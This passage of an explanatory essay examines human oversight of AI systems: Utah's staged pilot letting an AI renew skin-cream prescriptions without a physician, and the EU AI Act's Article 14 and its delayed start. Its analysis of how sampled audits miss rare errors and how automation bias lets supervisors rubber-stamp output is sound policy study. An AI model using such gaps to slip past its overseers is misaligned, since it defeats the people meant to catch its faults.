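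Schulman worried that regulators would be pressured to reserve for people work that AIs should be allowed to do, and physicians do have an interest in keeping a task for themselves. But the board's clinical reasons are serious, and its complaint did not stop the pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, reported incidents with Doctronic ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state before approval, and members helped develop Nolla's pilot.

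The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design because it turns continuous human review into "episodic" review. "Episodic" accurately describes stage three. Suppose five of the 4,500 prescriptions between the 501st and the 5,000th patient are dangerously wrong and nobody complains. A random 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Sampling finds common faults well but often misses rare ones, so the design relies heavily on the short list of creams to keep rare faults from being disastrous.

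### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
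- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

Almost none of this requires a person to approve an agent's actions. An agent that acts without approval could comply if a trained supervisor has a working stop button. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive the second check in areas such as policing and border control.

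The emphasis on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is sensible, given how badly people did in the approval experiments. But designing a system to make the bias easier to resist doesn't ensure that supervisors will resist it. A company could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper with a supervisor who would approve nearly anything.

A system is high-risk because of its intended use, not because it is autonomous or powerful. The category covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices, and AI for listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. Writing software isn't a listed use, so Claude Code can rewrite a company's whole website without Article 14 applying.

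Article 14 can still apply to an agent if a company sells it for one of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or acting as a safety component in a power grid. If a coding agent builds a hiring system, the finished system must allow human oversight, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each of the agent's commits. An AI like Nolla's would probably count as a high-risk medical device in Europe, but any rule that a physician must sign the prescription would come from medical law, not Article 14.

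### Why the dates moved

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed uses**, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| **AI in regulated products**, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Arguments about competitiveness played a documented part in the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, partly so that European industry could keep up with global competition. The European Commission refused. In September, Mario Draghi, who wrote the EU's 2024 report on its declining competitiveness, called for a halt to the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. In November, the Commission proposed the delay as part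 of a package of simpler digital rules meant to help European businesses compete.

The Commission's specific reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce them. That problem was real, and even a government indifferent to competition might have postponed rules that companies didn't yet know how to follow. Companies had asked for more time before the Commission agreed it was needed, but that order of events doesn't show how much their lobbying mattered.

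The delay also covers all the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, from record-keeping to cybersecurity. The delay is good evidence that competition can influence AI rules in general, but weaker evidence that anyone objected to human oversight in particular.

### When the rules compete

American states can compete over their rules much as vendors compete over their settings. The Utah Department of Commerce says in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that the state's AI office puts Utah "at the forefront" and sets a benchmark for the nation. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have similar programs for waiving rules, according to Hooper Lundy, and a bill from Senator Ted Cruz would allow waivers of federal rules for up to ten years. Soon after its Utah launch, Doctronic was reportedly discussing expansion with Texas, Arizona and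 Missouri, and Gizmodo also mentions a possible route to nationwide approval.

Utah's officials give reasons other than competition for joining what looks like the start of a race between states. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that people are unhappy with long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. A state with no rivals would have those problems too. Nolla already hopes to treat patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating flu and urinary tract infections, so the pressure to widen the waiver will continue whatever other states do.

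Federal law may also limit what a state can waive. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own requirements "but not federal ones", and asked whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah says its pilots don't interfere with federal authority.

The rules have clearly had some effect. Without a waiver, Nolla couldn't have dropped the physician for even one patient, and to get the waiver it had to accept a short list of creams, outside audits and a way to return to full review. No vendor of a coding agent had to accept comparable conditions before changing a default. But advance approval still ended after the hundredth patient, because the law left the decision to officials, who can be persuaded by evidence and also by the prospect of being first.

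Unlike an auto-approve setting, the waiver also expires. Utah can extend a pilot twice, by a year each time. If the legislature or the licensing regulators haven't changed the underlying rule by October 2029, Nolla will again need a physician for every prescription.
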